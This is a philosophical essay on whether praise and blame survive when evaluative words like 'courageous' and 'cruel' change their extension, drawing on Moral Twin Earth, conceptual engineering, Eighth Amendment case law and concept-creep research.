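The unlicensed dog is the more informative case, because few people would condemn its owner without the word "drelling". If people carry blame over to new cases by habit, as Stevenson thought, the word should make this owner look worse, at least at first. If Elstein and Hurka are right that people must judge an act bad before they apply such a word to it, volunteers should either refuse to call the owner's conduct drelling or treat the islanders' new usage as a mere label. Both theories predict blame in the case of the thirsty animal, but Elstein and Hurka's account predicts nearly as much blame without the word.

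The researchers could ask the same questions a month later to see whether the extra blame had faded. They could also tell another group that the islanders had kept their old criterion and learned a new fact, to compare redefinition with correction. They could add a second invented word that expressed praise, to test whether praise is not only easier to take back than blame but also easier to lose when a description changes.

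The main weakness of this design is that volunteers would have known "drelling" for about an hour, while Stevenson was describing habits that take years to form. Using "cruel" instead would avoid that problem, but many English speakers already think that neglect can be cruel, so the researchers couldn't be sure that they had changed anyone's criterion.

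## How far a concept's extension can change before it is a different concept

A value survives revision only if the concept it belongs to survives, so it matters how much a concept's extension can change before people are using a different concept. If the islanders came to use "drelling" only for keeping dogs without a licence, and volunteers went on despising whatever the word named, their contempt would be new even though the word was the same.

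In an imagined garrison town, people use "courage" only for facing danger in battle. A pharmacist there discovers that she has been mixing a children's medicine at the wrong strength. Nobody else would have found out, but she admits it at a public meeting so that parents can have their children examined, and she loses her shop. Her neighbours call her courageous, and within a few years the town uses the word both for soldiers who face danger and for people who admit serious faults in public. Only a retired sergeant objects that this isn't courage. Have the townspeople widened their concept of courage, or do they now use the word for a different concept?

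### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers have mostly approached such questions by comparing two communities rather than one community at two times. In 1952, Hare imagined a missionary on an island where people use "good" to praise those who are bold and collect many scalps, while the missionary uses it to praise the meek. Hare thought the missionary and the islanders disagreed about who was good, and he concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, retell the story, without endorsing its stereotypes, as an early example of this common argument.

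Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar argument in the 1990s against the theory that moral words work like "water". On Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, people use "water" for a liquid that seems just like ours but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. If one of them says "water is not H2O" and someone on Earth says "water is H2O", both are right, because they are talking about different liquids. Richard Boyd proposed that "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word.

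Horgan and Timmons replied with Moral Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that a different property regulates how people use moral words. Suppose that people on Earth call acts right when they have the best results, while their twins follow Kantian rules, such as never using a person merely as a means. On Boyd's theory, "right" would refer to different things on the two planets, so an Earthling who says it is right to sacrifice one person to save five wouldn't be contradicting a twin who says it is wrong, yet they do seem to disagree. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons call a theory "chauvinistic" if it misses real disagreements by tying a word's meaning too closely to how one group uses it. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) adds that nobody has the same feeling of disagreement about water, which strongly suggests that moral words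 don't work like names for natural kinds.

### "Fish", "right" and "courageous"

Christine Tiefensee's *Through thick and thin* (2023) extends the comparison to thick words. A word is semantically stable to the extent that it keeps its meaning when speakers differ in how they apply it or change how they apply it. The paper compares three words, each applied differently by two communities.

| Word | First community's use | Second community's use | Do they seem to disagree? |
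|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | Cold-blooded water animals with gills | Those animals and also mammals that live in water | Not about whether whales are fish |
| "Morally right" | Acts based on principles that everyone could follow | Acts with the best results | Yes, about sacrificing a few people for many |
| "Courageous" | People who stand up against moral wrongs at some risk | People who stand by friends and family at some risk | Not about a man who defends a stranger against bullies |

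On Tiefensee's disagreement test, two people who seem to contradict each other mean the same thing by the disputed word if they really disagree, but not if they are talking past each other. The two communities can agree on everything about whales and still use "fish" differently, so the word seems to have two meanings. "Morally right" seems to keep one meaning despite a much larger difference in use. She thinks the first community means something like "brave" by "courageous", and the second something like "loyal". Thick words would then be less stable in meaning than thin ones.

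Her judgment about "courageous" is less secure than the other two, because it depends on why the second community won't apply the word to the man who faced the bullies. If they say, "It was a splendid thing to do, but he had never met her," they probably do mean "loyal". But they might say that only a fool gets hurt for a stranger. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage as accepting harm for the sake of greater goods, they would then share the first community's concept and disagree about what is worth suffering for.

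Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, makes a similar complaint about the original example, arguing that Horgan and Timmons underdescribed it and that it loses its intuitive force once the details are filled in. Jorn Sonderholm later tried to debunk the intuitions themselves, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. But according to Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the example refutes any naturalist theory it applies to.

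In the garrison town, too, whether the sergeant shares his neighbours' concept of courage depends on why he doesn't call the pharmacist courageous. If he says that she did something fine and difficult that took honesty rather than courage, he seems to be using a different concept. If he says that losing a shop is no real hardship, he may share their concept and disagree about how much she suffered.

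### Why thick words would be less stable

The standard explanation is that thick words have a descriptive component and thin ones don't. A descriptive word like "fish" keeps its meaning only if its use varies little, so the descriptive part of "courageous" limits how far its use can vary too. If that part is "facing danger in battle", the town changed the word's meaning by calling the pharmacist courageous, but if it is only "accepting harm", the meaning may have stayed the same. Tiefensee points out that this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't explain why descriptive meanings are less stable.

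She prefers an explanation that doesn't split thick words into parts. It comes from inferentialism, the theory that a sentence's meaning depends on what people may infer it from and what they may infer from it. For example, people who understand "William is Charles's son" can infer that Charles is William's father. Inferentialists use "inference" broadly, so an inference can start from something people see or end in something they do. A man who sees a jumper may say "That's blue", and someone who hears that Charles needs help with his children may decide to babysit.

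An inference contributes to a word's meaning only if the word needs it to serve its function. Tiefensee, whose favourite colour is blue, might go from "This jumper is blue" to "I shall wear it". But that inference doesn't contribute to the meaning of "blue", because people use the word to keep track of their surroundings, and they could do that without her preference.

The function of some words is to let people talk about inferences. With "if", a speaker can state a step in reasoning that she would otherwise take silently. Tiefensee thinks moral words let people endorse steps that end in action. Suppose a neighbour reasons about a pharmacist, "She gave up her shop to protect the children, so I shall praise her." When he calls her courageous, he endorses this step as one that anybody may take, whatever their own preferences. Someone who calls it "instrumentally rational" to study all night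 endorses that step only for people who want to pass the exam.

All moral words have this function, but they differ in which considerations the steps may start from. For "morally right", almost any consideration will do. For "distributively just", the consideration must concern how something is distributed, and for "courageous", it must fit Elstein and Hurka's condition, which Tiefensee borrows. Thick and thin words therefore differ only in scope. The narrower a word's scope, the less speakers can vary their use of it without misusing it.

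This lets thin words keep their meaning even when what they apply to changes greatly. Tiefensee imagines a woman who reasons "Today is Tuesday, so I shall lie to Charles" and calls the lie morally right for that reason. Tiefensee accepts that she still understands "morally right". Foot, who denied that anyone could think it rude merely to walk slowly up to a front door, would probably have doubted that this woman was making a moral judgment at all.

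A defender of the standard view could also say that Tiefensee has kept the descriptive component and renamed it. The condition about risking harm for greater goods limits the use of "courageous" on both accounts, so the two accounts should mostly agree about which revisions preserve the concept. They differ more over revaluation. On Tiefensee's account, the function of "courageous" is to endorse responses such as praise, so if the townspeople stopped endorsing them, no separate descriptive meaning would remain. The praise carries over to new cases as long as people use the same concept.

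The pharmacist easily meets Tiefensee's condition, since she accepted the loss of her livelihood for the sake of the children's health. The town's old usage looks strange, though. Tiefensee says it would be a misuse of "courageous" to exclude people who risk harm for strangers, and excluding everyone but soldiers seems no better. Perhaps the townspeople had never thought about cases outside battle, in which case they could include the pharmacist without changing the concept. But if they had considered such cases and firmly rejected them, they probably had a narrower concept of battlefield courage and have now replaced it. The list of people they had called courageous might be the same in both cases.

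### Disagreeing about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell deny that two people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. Two sports fans can agree on every fact about the racehorse Secretariat and still argue about whether he was an athlete. They may be using "athlete" in different senses, and each may be trying to get the other to adopt theirs. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people argue about how to use a word by using it, often without realising it. They see Stevenson's persuasive definitions as a forerunner of the idea, but they don't share his emotivism. They argue only that disputes could often be negotiations of this kind, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the two sides share a meaning. They don't claim that any particular moral dispute has to be one.

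If they are right, the disagreement test is better at showing that two people mean different things by a word than that they mean the same thing. The Earthlings and their twins might disagree about which acts should be called "right" while meaning different things by it, so "right" may be less stable than it seems. But if two people seem to contradict each other and don't actually disagree about anything, it's hard to see how they could mean the same thing, because one would then be denying what the other had said. The possibility of negotiation therefore weakens the evidence that thin words are stable more than it weakens the evidence that thick words are not.

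The argument in the garrison town could easily be a negotiation. Suppose the council awards a medal for courage each year. The sergeant agrees that the pharmacist risked a great deal and deserves admiration, but he wants to reserve the word and the medal for soldiers, because the town may need people to fight for it again. This is a sensible thing to argue about, and convincing everyone that they had been using two concepts wouldn't settle who should get the medal. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a similar point about Moral Twin Earth. A visitor who knew what was right in our sense and what was right in the twins' sense would still have to decide which to act on.

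In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about value are negotiations but objects to the idea that people justify their preferred use of a word by its existing social role. Rast distinguishes a core meaning, which speakers share because they need to coordinate their behaviour, from a further meaning that they dispute. This somewhat resembles Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept and rival conceptions of it. The sergeant and his neighbours might share the core idea of standing firm at some cost to oneself and disagree about the rest. That core would then stay fixed through the revision, though it might be too vague to settle who was right about the pharmacist.

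### Changing a concept on purpose

Conceptual engineers try to revise concepts deliberately, and critics often accuse them of changing the subject. Haslanger's *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019) answers this charge. On her view, a concept's content is the way it divides actual and possible things into those it covers and those it doesn't. If a concept had its content essentially, nobody could revise what it covers, only replace the concept with another. But Haslanger thinks of a concept as a set of abilities that people share for noticing certain things and responding to them together. People might keep roughly the same abilities and direct them at a somewhat different set of things.

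Haslanger's simplest example is the metre. Scientists have redefined it at least six times since 1798, and some of the new definitions changed its length very slightly. It would be odd to say they introduced a new concept each time. She admits that this is an easy case, because scientists stipulate what a metre is and know what they want it for.

Marriage is a harder case. For centuries, people in the West assumed that it joined one man and one woman. It also regulated sexual intimacy, gave children a home and created households that shared resources. Same-sex couples were already doing some of these things before the law recognised their marriages. Haslanger suggests that the concept could expand to include them and remain the same concept, because the larger set of couples would have the same place in society as the smaller set had. She presents this as a coherent possibility without insisting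 that it is what happened. She also thinks that keeping the word "marriage" mattered in practice, because the struggle for equal rights and respect would probably have taken longer if people had recognised only "life partnerships".

This criterion depends on a concept's function, which for Haslanger is the part it plays in some larger system. Bees pollinate plants in one system and make honey in another, and which function we care about depends on what we want to explain. Courage also has different functions in different systems. In the garrison, praise for courage keeps soldiers from running away, so that each can rely on the others. Admitting a mistake with a medicine contributes nothing to that. In the town as a whole, such praise encourages people to accept hardship when others need them to, so the pharmacist counts as courageous along with the soldiers. The sergeant and his neighbours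 can each choose the system that supports their own answer. Haslanger acknowledges this kind of difficulty, offers no algorithm for revising concepts, and says that people have to use their judgment.

We can't expect a revised concept to keep every function of the old one. Haslanger points out that marriage once helped to keep women in poorly paid jobs, because both employers and women expected that women would leave work when they married. Someone who expands the concept of marriage needn't preserve that function. But people must then decide which functions matter to whether the concept is still the same, and they will probably base that decision partly on their values.

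### Is the same function enough?

Herman Cappelen doubts that words have any informative function to preserve. People use "freedom" to promote freedom, to make fun of it and to undermine it, and he thinks all these uses reliably have in common is that they let people talk about freedom. Kazankov replies that some uses matter more to people than others. Someone might use a ruler to measure things, open envelopes and scrape off dust, but most people would be ready to throw it away only if they no longer needed to measure anything. He therefore defines a word's function for a group by the effects that centrally motivate its members to keep the word.

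We can apply Kazankov's definition to the garrison town by asking whether the townspeople would stop talking about courage if peace became permanent. If they would, they were keeping the word mainly to encourage soldiers, and the new usage has a different function. If they would keep it to honour anyone who suffers for other people's sake, its function has survived the revision. Under this definition, the regiment and the pharmacist's neighbours could also have kept the word for different reasons all along.

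He counts evaluation as part of the function of many thick words. If "courageous" still applied to the same soldiers but was no longer used to praise them, it would have lost an important part of its function.

Still, sharing a function doesn't seem to be enough to make two concepts the same. Kazankov notes that several philosophers use function to explain when two concepts have the same subject, or how far people may revise one, and that others are sceptical. He mostly uses it for other purposes, such as deciding whether a word in an unfamiliar language is similar enough to one of ours for our assessment of ours to apply to it too. Someone who swaps a sundial for a wristwatch has replaced the sundial, even though both tell the time. Similarly, the garrison might find that praising obedience kept soldiers in line just as well as praising courage. "Obedient" would then have taken over the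 function of "courageous", but obedience still wouldn't be courage. For the concept to stay the same, some of the old description has to remain as well, such as the idea that the person accepts a serious harm.

### What people need the concept for

In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) is willing to grant that concepts never change and that people only switch between them. On that view, the townspeople may well have exchanged one concept of courage for another. He is more concerned with whether they have good reason to use the new one.

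A thick concept affects which considerations people treat as reasons. Once the neighbours count admitting a fault as courageous, they treat the pharmacist's confession as a reason to admire her. Queloz asks why people should recognise such reasons at all, and looks for the answer in the needs a concept meets. The garrison town may need some of its members to accept harm that would otherwise fall on people who can't protect themselves. In war those members are soldiers, and at the pharmacy it was the pharmacist who had mixed the medicine. The same need could then justify praising both the soldiers and the pharmacist, even if the old and new uses of "courage" express different concepts.

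The sergeant could accept all this and still prefer two words. The town can already call the pharmacist honest, and it may also need a word for people who stay steady in battle. Whether one word would serve the town well for both traits depends partly on whether people who admit their faults also tend to stay steady in battle. If the traits are largely unrelated, a single word could lead the council to put the wrong person in charge of the walls.

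People can also be mistaken about what they need. Kazankov reports that Queloz, in earlier work, counted only the concerns that a concept's users would still endorse on reflection. Kazankov drops this restriction because people keep some words for bad reasons or because of false beliefs, as when they used "race" to pick out supposed biological essences. A town may have kept a word of praise out of vanity or fear, so Kazankov's broader notion is better for explaining why the praise carried over to new cases. Queloz's narrower notion is more useful for deciding whether the praise should carry over.

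Suppose the town's politicians notice how much people admire the pharmacist and begin to confess publicly to small faults that everyone has already forgiven. Their supporters call them courageous. Most of the accounts agree about this case. Tiefensee says it is a misuse of "courageous" to apply it to people who stand up against wrongs only when the risk is practically non-existent, and these politicians risk nothing. Their confessions also don't protect anybody, so the need that might have justified praising both the soldiers and the pharmacist gives the town no reason to praise the politicians. If people keep applauding, they are probably responding to the word "courageous" itself.

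## "Cruel" in American law and the widening of harm concepts

American law provides a real record of how judges have used "cruel", whereas the garrison town is invented, so nobody can check how its people would use "courageous". The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. Its wording hasn't changed, but the Supreme Court has used it to forbid punishments that were lawful in 1791, and the justices have had to give their reasons in writing.

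The link between calling a punishment cruel and prohibiting it is simpler in American law than in ordinary speech. No American government may inflict a cruel and unusual punishment, so a punishment is banned as soon as the Supreme Court classifies it as one. This rule doesn't explain why the justices classify it that way. They might decide that the punishment is intolerable and call it cruel for that reason, or they might broaden the meaning of "cruel" and ban the punishment as a result.

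### From torture to the loss of citizenship

The U.S. Supreme Court at first took the clause to forbid little besides torture. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Justice William Douglas recalled that earlier justices had assumed a death sentence wasn't cruel unless the manner of execution was "inhuman and barbarous". But he also quoted the Court's 1910 statement that the ban "may acquire meaning as public opinion becomes enlightened by a humane justice". The prisoner in the 1910 case had been sentenced to twelve years of hard labour in irons for falsifying records.

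In May 1944 Albert Trop, an American private in French Morocco, escaped from a military prison and gave himself up less than a day later. A court-martial convicted him of desertion. When he applied for a passport in 1952, he learned that he had lost his citizenship under a federal statute that took it from soldiers dishonourably discharged for deserting in wartime. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the nine justices, called the loss of citizenship a cruel and unusual punishment. He admitted that it involved no physical mistreatment, but said it destroyed a person's standing in organised society and left him at the mercy of whatever country he happened to be in. Warren wrote that the meaning of the Eighth Amendment isn't fixed and must come from "evolving standards of decency", which show how far a society has matured.

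Whether Warren redefined "cruel" depends on the earlier criterion. If a punishment had to torment the body to count as cruel, he changed the criterion. He thought the clause had always protected human dignity, and on that reading he applied an old criterion to a punishment the Court hadn't considered before. New facts may also have mattered, since the refugees of the 1930s and 1940s had shown what happens to people whom no country will accept. Either way, he explained what was bad about statelessness rather than relying only on the force of the word.

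Warren declined to say the same of the death penalty. As long as people still widely accepted it, he wrote, it couldn't violate "the constitutional concept of cruelty". This suggests that execution could become cruel without becoming more painful, just because people had stopped accepting it. Foot thought that some rudeness works this way, since keeping a hat on indoors is rude only while people take it as a sign of disrespect. Cruelty seems to depend much less on convention, since a flogging hurts whether or not people accept flogging.

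### Two reversals on the death penalty

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court forbade states to execute people with intellectual disabilities, which the Court had allowed in 1989. A jury had convicted Daryl Atkins, whose measured IQ was 59, of murdering an airman during a robbery.

The majority first counted state laws. In 1989 only two of the states with a death penalty had exempted people with intellectual disabilities. By 2002 eighteen had, and none had reversed its exemption. The justices then judged for themselves that people with these disabilities are less able to control their impulses and learn from experience, so they are less to blame for their crimes and don't deserve the severest punishment. The justices added that the threat of execution is less likely to deter such people.

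For the word "unusual", this was close to a correction. Among the states that regularly executed people and had no exemption, only five had executed anyone with a known IQ below 70 since 1989. The justices could keep rarity as the criterion and reach a new verdict because the practice had changed, so nobody need have been mistaken in 1989.

A new fact about cruelty is harder to find. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) that defendants could already argue under the 1989 ruling that a disability made them less able to control their impulses. Legislators, and then justices, had come to give this more weight. The *Atkins* majority said that it judged punishments by the standards that "currently prevail". So perhaps the criterion was always "whatever offends against present standards of decency", and only the standards changed. Such a change would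 be neither a correction nor a redefinition, though it is easy to mistake for either.

The majority may not have been revising "cruel". In a footnote, it said it read the clause as forbidding every excessive punishment, as well as cruel and unusual ones that might not be excessive. In 1962 the Court had said that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual for the "crime" of having a common cold. A day in prison isn't torture, so the objection must be that a person with a cold has done nothing to deserve it. If "cruel" in the clause partly means undeserved, it contains an embedded evaluation, and judges who change their minds about what people deserve will change what they call cruel without changing what the word means.

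Three years later, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), five Supreme Court justices extended the ban to people who had committed their crimes before they were eighteen, which also reversed a 1989 ruling. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that young people are less mature than adults, give in more easily to pressure and have characters that are still forming. He cited psychological studies, but he also introduced the point about immaturity with the words "as any parent knows". Parents already knew this in 1989, so the ruling looks less like a correction than the studies alone would suggest.

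Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that the majority was changing the law and hiding that it was doing so. He said it had announced "that the Constitution has changed", rather than that the earlier decision was wrong. He also disputed the evidence. Only 47% of the states with a death penalty exempted offenders under eighteen, and the majority found a national consensus by also counting the states without one. Scalia compared this to including the Amish in a survey about electric cars.

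Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent in *Roper* reveals more about how "cruel" is used. She wrote that as a legislator she would be inclined to vote for a minimum age of eighteen for the death penalty, but she wouldn't hold that the Constitution required it. She saw no clear consensus and thought that some seventeen-year-old murderers were mature enough to deserve execution. Her preference for a different law wasn't enough to make her call the existing one cruel and unusual.

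Florida's constitution had banned "cruel or unusual" punishment, and the state's highest court ruled that this protected a defendant who was under seventeen at the time of the murder. As Scalia noted, voters then replaced "or" with "and". That amendment could change what the law covered without anybody changing their mind about what is cruel.

### Dworkin's concepts and conceptions

If Scalia was right, the majority in *Roper* had to say that executing a seventeen-year-old was constitutional in 1989 and unconstitutional in 2005. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had offered a way to avoid this conclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977).

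Dworkin imagined a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he wouldn't agree that he meant only those. His children might convince him that something he had never thought of was unfair, or that one of his own examples wasn't, and he could say that his instruction had covered this all along. Dworkin said that the father had given them the *concept* of fairness, not his own *conception* of it, which is a particular view about which acts are fair and why.

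Dworkin thought that the framers of the Eighth Amendment banned what is cruel, not what they believed to be cruel. Most of them accepted hanging, but he thought they could have been wrong about whether it was cruel. He complained that people who defend new rulings by saying that ideas of cruelty change over time make their own case look weak, since they seem to admit that judges are altering what the Constitution enacted. In his view, judges can't enforce the ban without deciding for themselves what is cruel.

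On this view, each ruling is either a correction or a mistake, but about morality rather than IQ scores. If it is cruel to execute a seventeen-year-old, it was also cruel in 1989 and in 1791. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "just", the villagers' change of mind about how to divide the grain was likewise either a moral correction or a moral mistake.

The Court's reasoning differed somewhat from what Dworkin recommended. In his view, a count of state laws is at most evidence of what is cruel, so the rack would still be cruel even if most states brought it back. That is less clear under the evolving-standards test, although the justices' own judgment would presumably have stopped them from approving the rack.

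There must also be some limit to how far a conception can stray. If the children decide that fairness means letting the eldest win every game, their father will probably say that they have stopped following his instruction. The distinction between concepts and conceptions doesn't give a rule for setting that limit, and neither did a shared function in the garrison town. But the distinction does explain how a ban can keep its force while people revise the list, since the authority belongs to the concept and each new conception inherits it.

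### A meaning fixed in 1791

Originalists think that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted. Scalia argued in his reply to Dworkin in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that the people of 1791 had written their own assessment of cruelty into law, not a moral principle for later generations to apply. Otherwise, he argued, the clause would give no protection against a more brutal later generation. In *Roper* he pointed out that, when the amendment was new, the law in theory allowed the execution of a seven-year-old.

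His worry about a brutal future is a good objection to the evolving-standards test, because standards can get worse. It is a weaker objection to Dworkin, who didn't think a brutal society's opinions could make its punishments less cruel. But Dworkin did have to trust the judges in such a society to notice that the punishments were still cruel.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Hamm*, wrote that "cruel" "originally meant what it usually means now". He quoted an 1828 American dictionary whose definitions included "savage" and "barbarous". English law prescribed hanging for ordinary criminals but allowed disembowelling, beheading and quartering for treason. Thomas thought the cruelty lay in the terror, pain or disgrace that such methods added to death. In his view, executing somebody with a low IQ adds none of these, so he wanted the Court to overrule *Atkins*.

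Thomas and Dworkin therefore agree that "cruel" has meant the same thing since 1791, but disagree about how far that meaning determines which punishments are cruel. "Savage" and "barbarous" are themselves thick words, so a judge who follows the dictionary must still decide which punishments are barbarous, and could decide differently from people in 1791. To fix the list of cruel punishments as well as the meaning of the word, an originalist must also rely on people's judgments at the time about which punishments were cruel, as Scalia did.

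An originalist's list of cruel punishments can still grow. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), Russell Bucklew, who had blood-filled tumours in his head and throat, argued that a lethal injection might make him choke on his own blood. Five justices ruled against him. They said that the Constitution doesn't guarantee a painless death and that a method is cruel only if it adds terror, pain or disgrace to the death sentence itself. The prisoner also has to identify a practical alternative that would hurt much less. Under this criterion, a discovery about how a drug works could add an old method to the list as a plain correction, but a change of attitude could not.

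The legal scholar John Stinneford argued in 2008 that "unusual" originally meant contrary to long usage, and the majority in *Bucklew* cited his work. He later argued that "cruel" meant unjustly harsh. On his account, the clause was mainly a barrier against harsh innovations, so public enthusiasm for a new punishment wouldn't make it acceptable. But a traditional punishment could lose its protection if people stopped using it for long enough. Stinneford is an originalist, yet he thinks the clause limits disproportionate sentences as well as painful methods. If he is right that "cruel" meant unjustly harsh, the word was evaluative from the beginning, and originalists disagree only about whose sense of justice should determine what counts as cruel.

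### The Court since 2019

Thomas listed six cases, starting in 2019, in which the Court decided Eighth Amendment questions without the evolving-standards test. One of them was *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), about an Oregon city that fined homeless people for camping in public and could jail them for doing it again. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the clause concerns the "method or kind of punishment" a government may impose after a conviction, as Reason's *Supreme Court Rules That Punishing the Homeless for Sleeping Outside Isn't 'Cruel'* reported. On this reading, the clause doesn't limit what a government may treat as a crime.

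If the majority was right about the history, it was correcting a mistaken theory of the clause. A critic objected in The Regulatory Review's *Supreme Court Allows Cities to Punish Homelessness* (2024) that Gorsuch claimed to follow the original meaning but didn't seriously engage with the history. On that view, the majority narrowed the clause's meaning and presented the new meaning as the original one.

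The Court hasn't overruled *Atkins*, and its latest case on the subject ended without a ruling. Joseph Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for a murder in 1997, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. Alabama law requires an IQ of 70 or below for intellectual disability, but tests are imprecise, and his score of 72 was consistent with a true IQ as low as 69. A federal court considered this along with evidence about his schooling and everyday abilities and found him intellectually disabled. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal in *Hamm*, which left that decision in place. The justices divided five to four (Dwyer, 2026, *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*).

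The Court's 2014 rule about imprecise tests is the clearest correction in this line of cases. Florida had refused to consider further evidence once a prisoner scored above 70. The Court pointed out that someone who scores 71 may have a true IQ of 70, in which case the protection applies to that person for the same reason as to everyone else it covers. The Court didn't change what intellectual disability is or why it matters.

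If the Court overruled *Atkins*, executing a man like Smith would no longer be "cruel and unusual" in law, but hardly anyone would think it had become less cruel. Lawyers' use of the phrase now partly differs from everyone else's, because its legal use depends so much on who has the authority to apply it. The rulings are good evidence of how people reason when they extend an evaluative word, but weaker evidence of what happens to the word in ordinary speech.

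### Concept creep

Ordinary speakers can widen a word without giving reasons, and often without noticing. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had been doing this for decades with their concepts of harm. "Abuse" once meant mainly physical or sexual mistreatment but came to include emotional abuse and neglect. "Bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Researchers then applied it to adults at work and to messages online, and some no longer required the aggression to be repeated or deliberate. "Trauma" first meant a bodily wound, then came to include the psychological effects of terrible events, and later those of less severe events.

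Haslam called a concept's spread to new kinds of harm *horizontal* creep and its spread to milder harm *vertical* creep. The dog owner who forgot to leave water is a case of horizontal creep, and real communities have widened "abuse" in the same way.

Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, list three possible causes of this widening: a growing sensitivity to harm, a fall in how common serious harm is, and deliberate campaigns by what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "opprobrium entrepreneurs". Only the campaigners are offering anything like a persuasive definition.

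When a concept of harm widens to include milder cases, people might condemn those cases as strongly as the typical ones, or the word might come to express weaker condemnation. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin et al., 2023) reports some evidence of weakening. People who had read about marginal examples of workplace bullying or trauma judged that kind of harm less serious than did people who had read about typical examples. They seem to have judged partly by the cases they had in mind, not only by the name. This counts against the idea that a word carries a fixed amount of blame that speakers can attach to anything.

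These were short-term effects on volunteers, however. To find out what has happened over decades, researchers have to search old texts.

### Measuring breadth and sentiment separately

Historical linguists have long known that a word's evaluation can change along with its description. The Old English words *cnafa* and *cniht* both meant a boy or a servant, but they became "knave" and "knight".

To measure such changes separately, Baes and colleagues studied "mental health" and "mental illness" between 1970 and 2016, using 793,942 abstracts from psychology journals and 244,552 general American texts, including novels, newspapers and transcripts of speech. For sentiment, they looked up how pleasant people had rated the words within five places of each phrase, on a scale from 1 to 9. For breadth, they sampled sentences containing the phrase, used a language model to turn each one into a list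 of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average distance between the lists. They applied the same measures to "perception" as a neutral comparison.

| Phrase | Texts | Range of contexts | Nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mental health" | Psychology | Wider | Less pleasant |
| "Mental health" | General | Narrower | Less pleasant |
| "Mental illness" | Psychology | Wider | Less pleasant |
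| "Mental illness" | General | No trend reported | More pleasant |
| "Perception" | Psychology | Wider | No trend reported |
| "Perception" | General | Wider | Less pleasant |

Breadth and sentiment didn't change together consistently. "Mental health" came to appear near less pleasant words both where its use widened and where it narrowed. But the neutral word also changed, so some of the widening in psychology may only reflect psychologists writing about more subjects. The sentiment results for general texts are even weaker, because they start in 1990 and only about half of the words near the two mental health phrases had ratings.

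The researchers also measured intensity by counting how often writers put one of eleven adjectives, such as "severe" or "serious", in front of each phrase. If writers need to say "severe mental illness" more often, the plain phrase has probably come to suggest something milder. This use rose and later fell in psychology texts but showed no trend in general texts. In psychology texts, the words around both phrases also came to convey more agitated emotions. Baes and colleagues concluded that the concepts had inflated and that people had become more concerned about them.

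"Mental illness" isn't a word of blame, so this study can't show whether condemnation survives a wider use. Studies of other words come a little closer. According to Baes and colleagues, earlier work found that "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" had all broadened in academic psychology, but the evidence on intensity was mixed. In *The Semantic Inflation of "Trauma" in Psychology* (2023), Baes and other colleagues found that psychologists had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts. Xiao and colleagues, also in 2023, expected the same for "anxiety" and "depression" but found the opposite. The emotional strength of the surrounding language has therefore changed differently for different words, so we can't assume that widening a word weakens it.

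Even for "bullying", the pleasantness of nearby words would be a poor measure of blame. People who hate bullying write about supporting its victims and helping them recover, and "support" and "recover" are pleasant words. Baes and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the context misses what the word itself contributes. The methods are also difficult to check. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) found no widely used benchmark that tests for several kinds of change at once, such as new senses, new neighbouring words and new subjects of discussion.

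### When clear cases become rare

David Levari and colleagues tested one possible cause of concept creep in 2018. They showed volunteers hundreds of dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became less frequent, the volunteers started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the experimenters warned them about it and paid them to stay consistent. Volunteers who looked for threatening faces likewise began to find neutral faces threatening as threatening ones became less frequent.

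In another experiment, volunteers acted as an ethics committee and decided whether to allow proposed scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers began to reject milder ones of a kind they had previously approved. Nobody had told them anything new about those proposals or argued for a stricter standard.

Devine and colleagues later found the same drift with both dots and ethical judgments, though it was weaker in older adults than in younger ones. Levari argued in 2022 that people judge each case by its place among the cases they have recently seen, and he found conditions in which the drift disappeared.

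The experiment is useful here because it included dots. If people widen "blue" and "unethical" in the same circumstances, a wider use of "cruel" or "bullying" needn't come from a change in values, or from anything peculiar to evaluative words. A similar effect may have contributed to the Eighth Amendment cases. A judge who never sees a flogging may find other punishments harsher than a judge who sees one every week does. But "unethical" is a thin word, so the experiment doesn't show how blame attaches to a description. It also lasted less than an hour, while the law changed over generations, with lawyers on both sides arguing about each step.

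### Which changed first?

Suppose researchers find that newspapers now use "bullying" for leaving a colleague out of meetings, and that the word sounds as harsh as it did in 1980. People might have begun applying the word to exclusion and come to blame it as they already blamed other bullying. They might have decided that exclusion was wrong first, and then used the word to say so. Or workplaces might have changed so that being left out does more damage than before. Each explanation could produce the same newspaper usage, and all three could be true at once.

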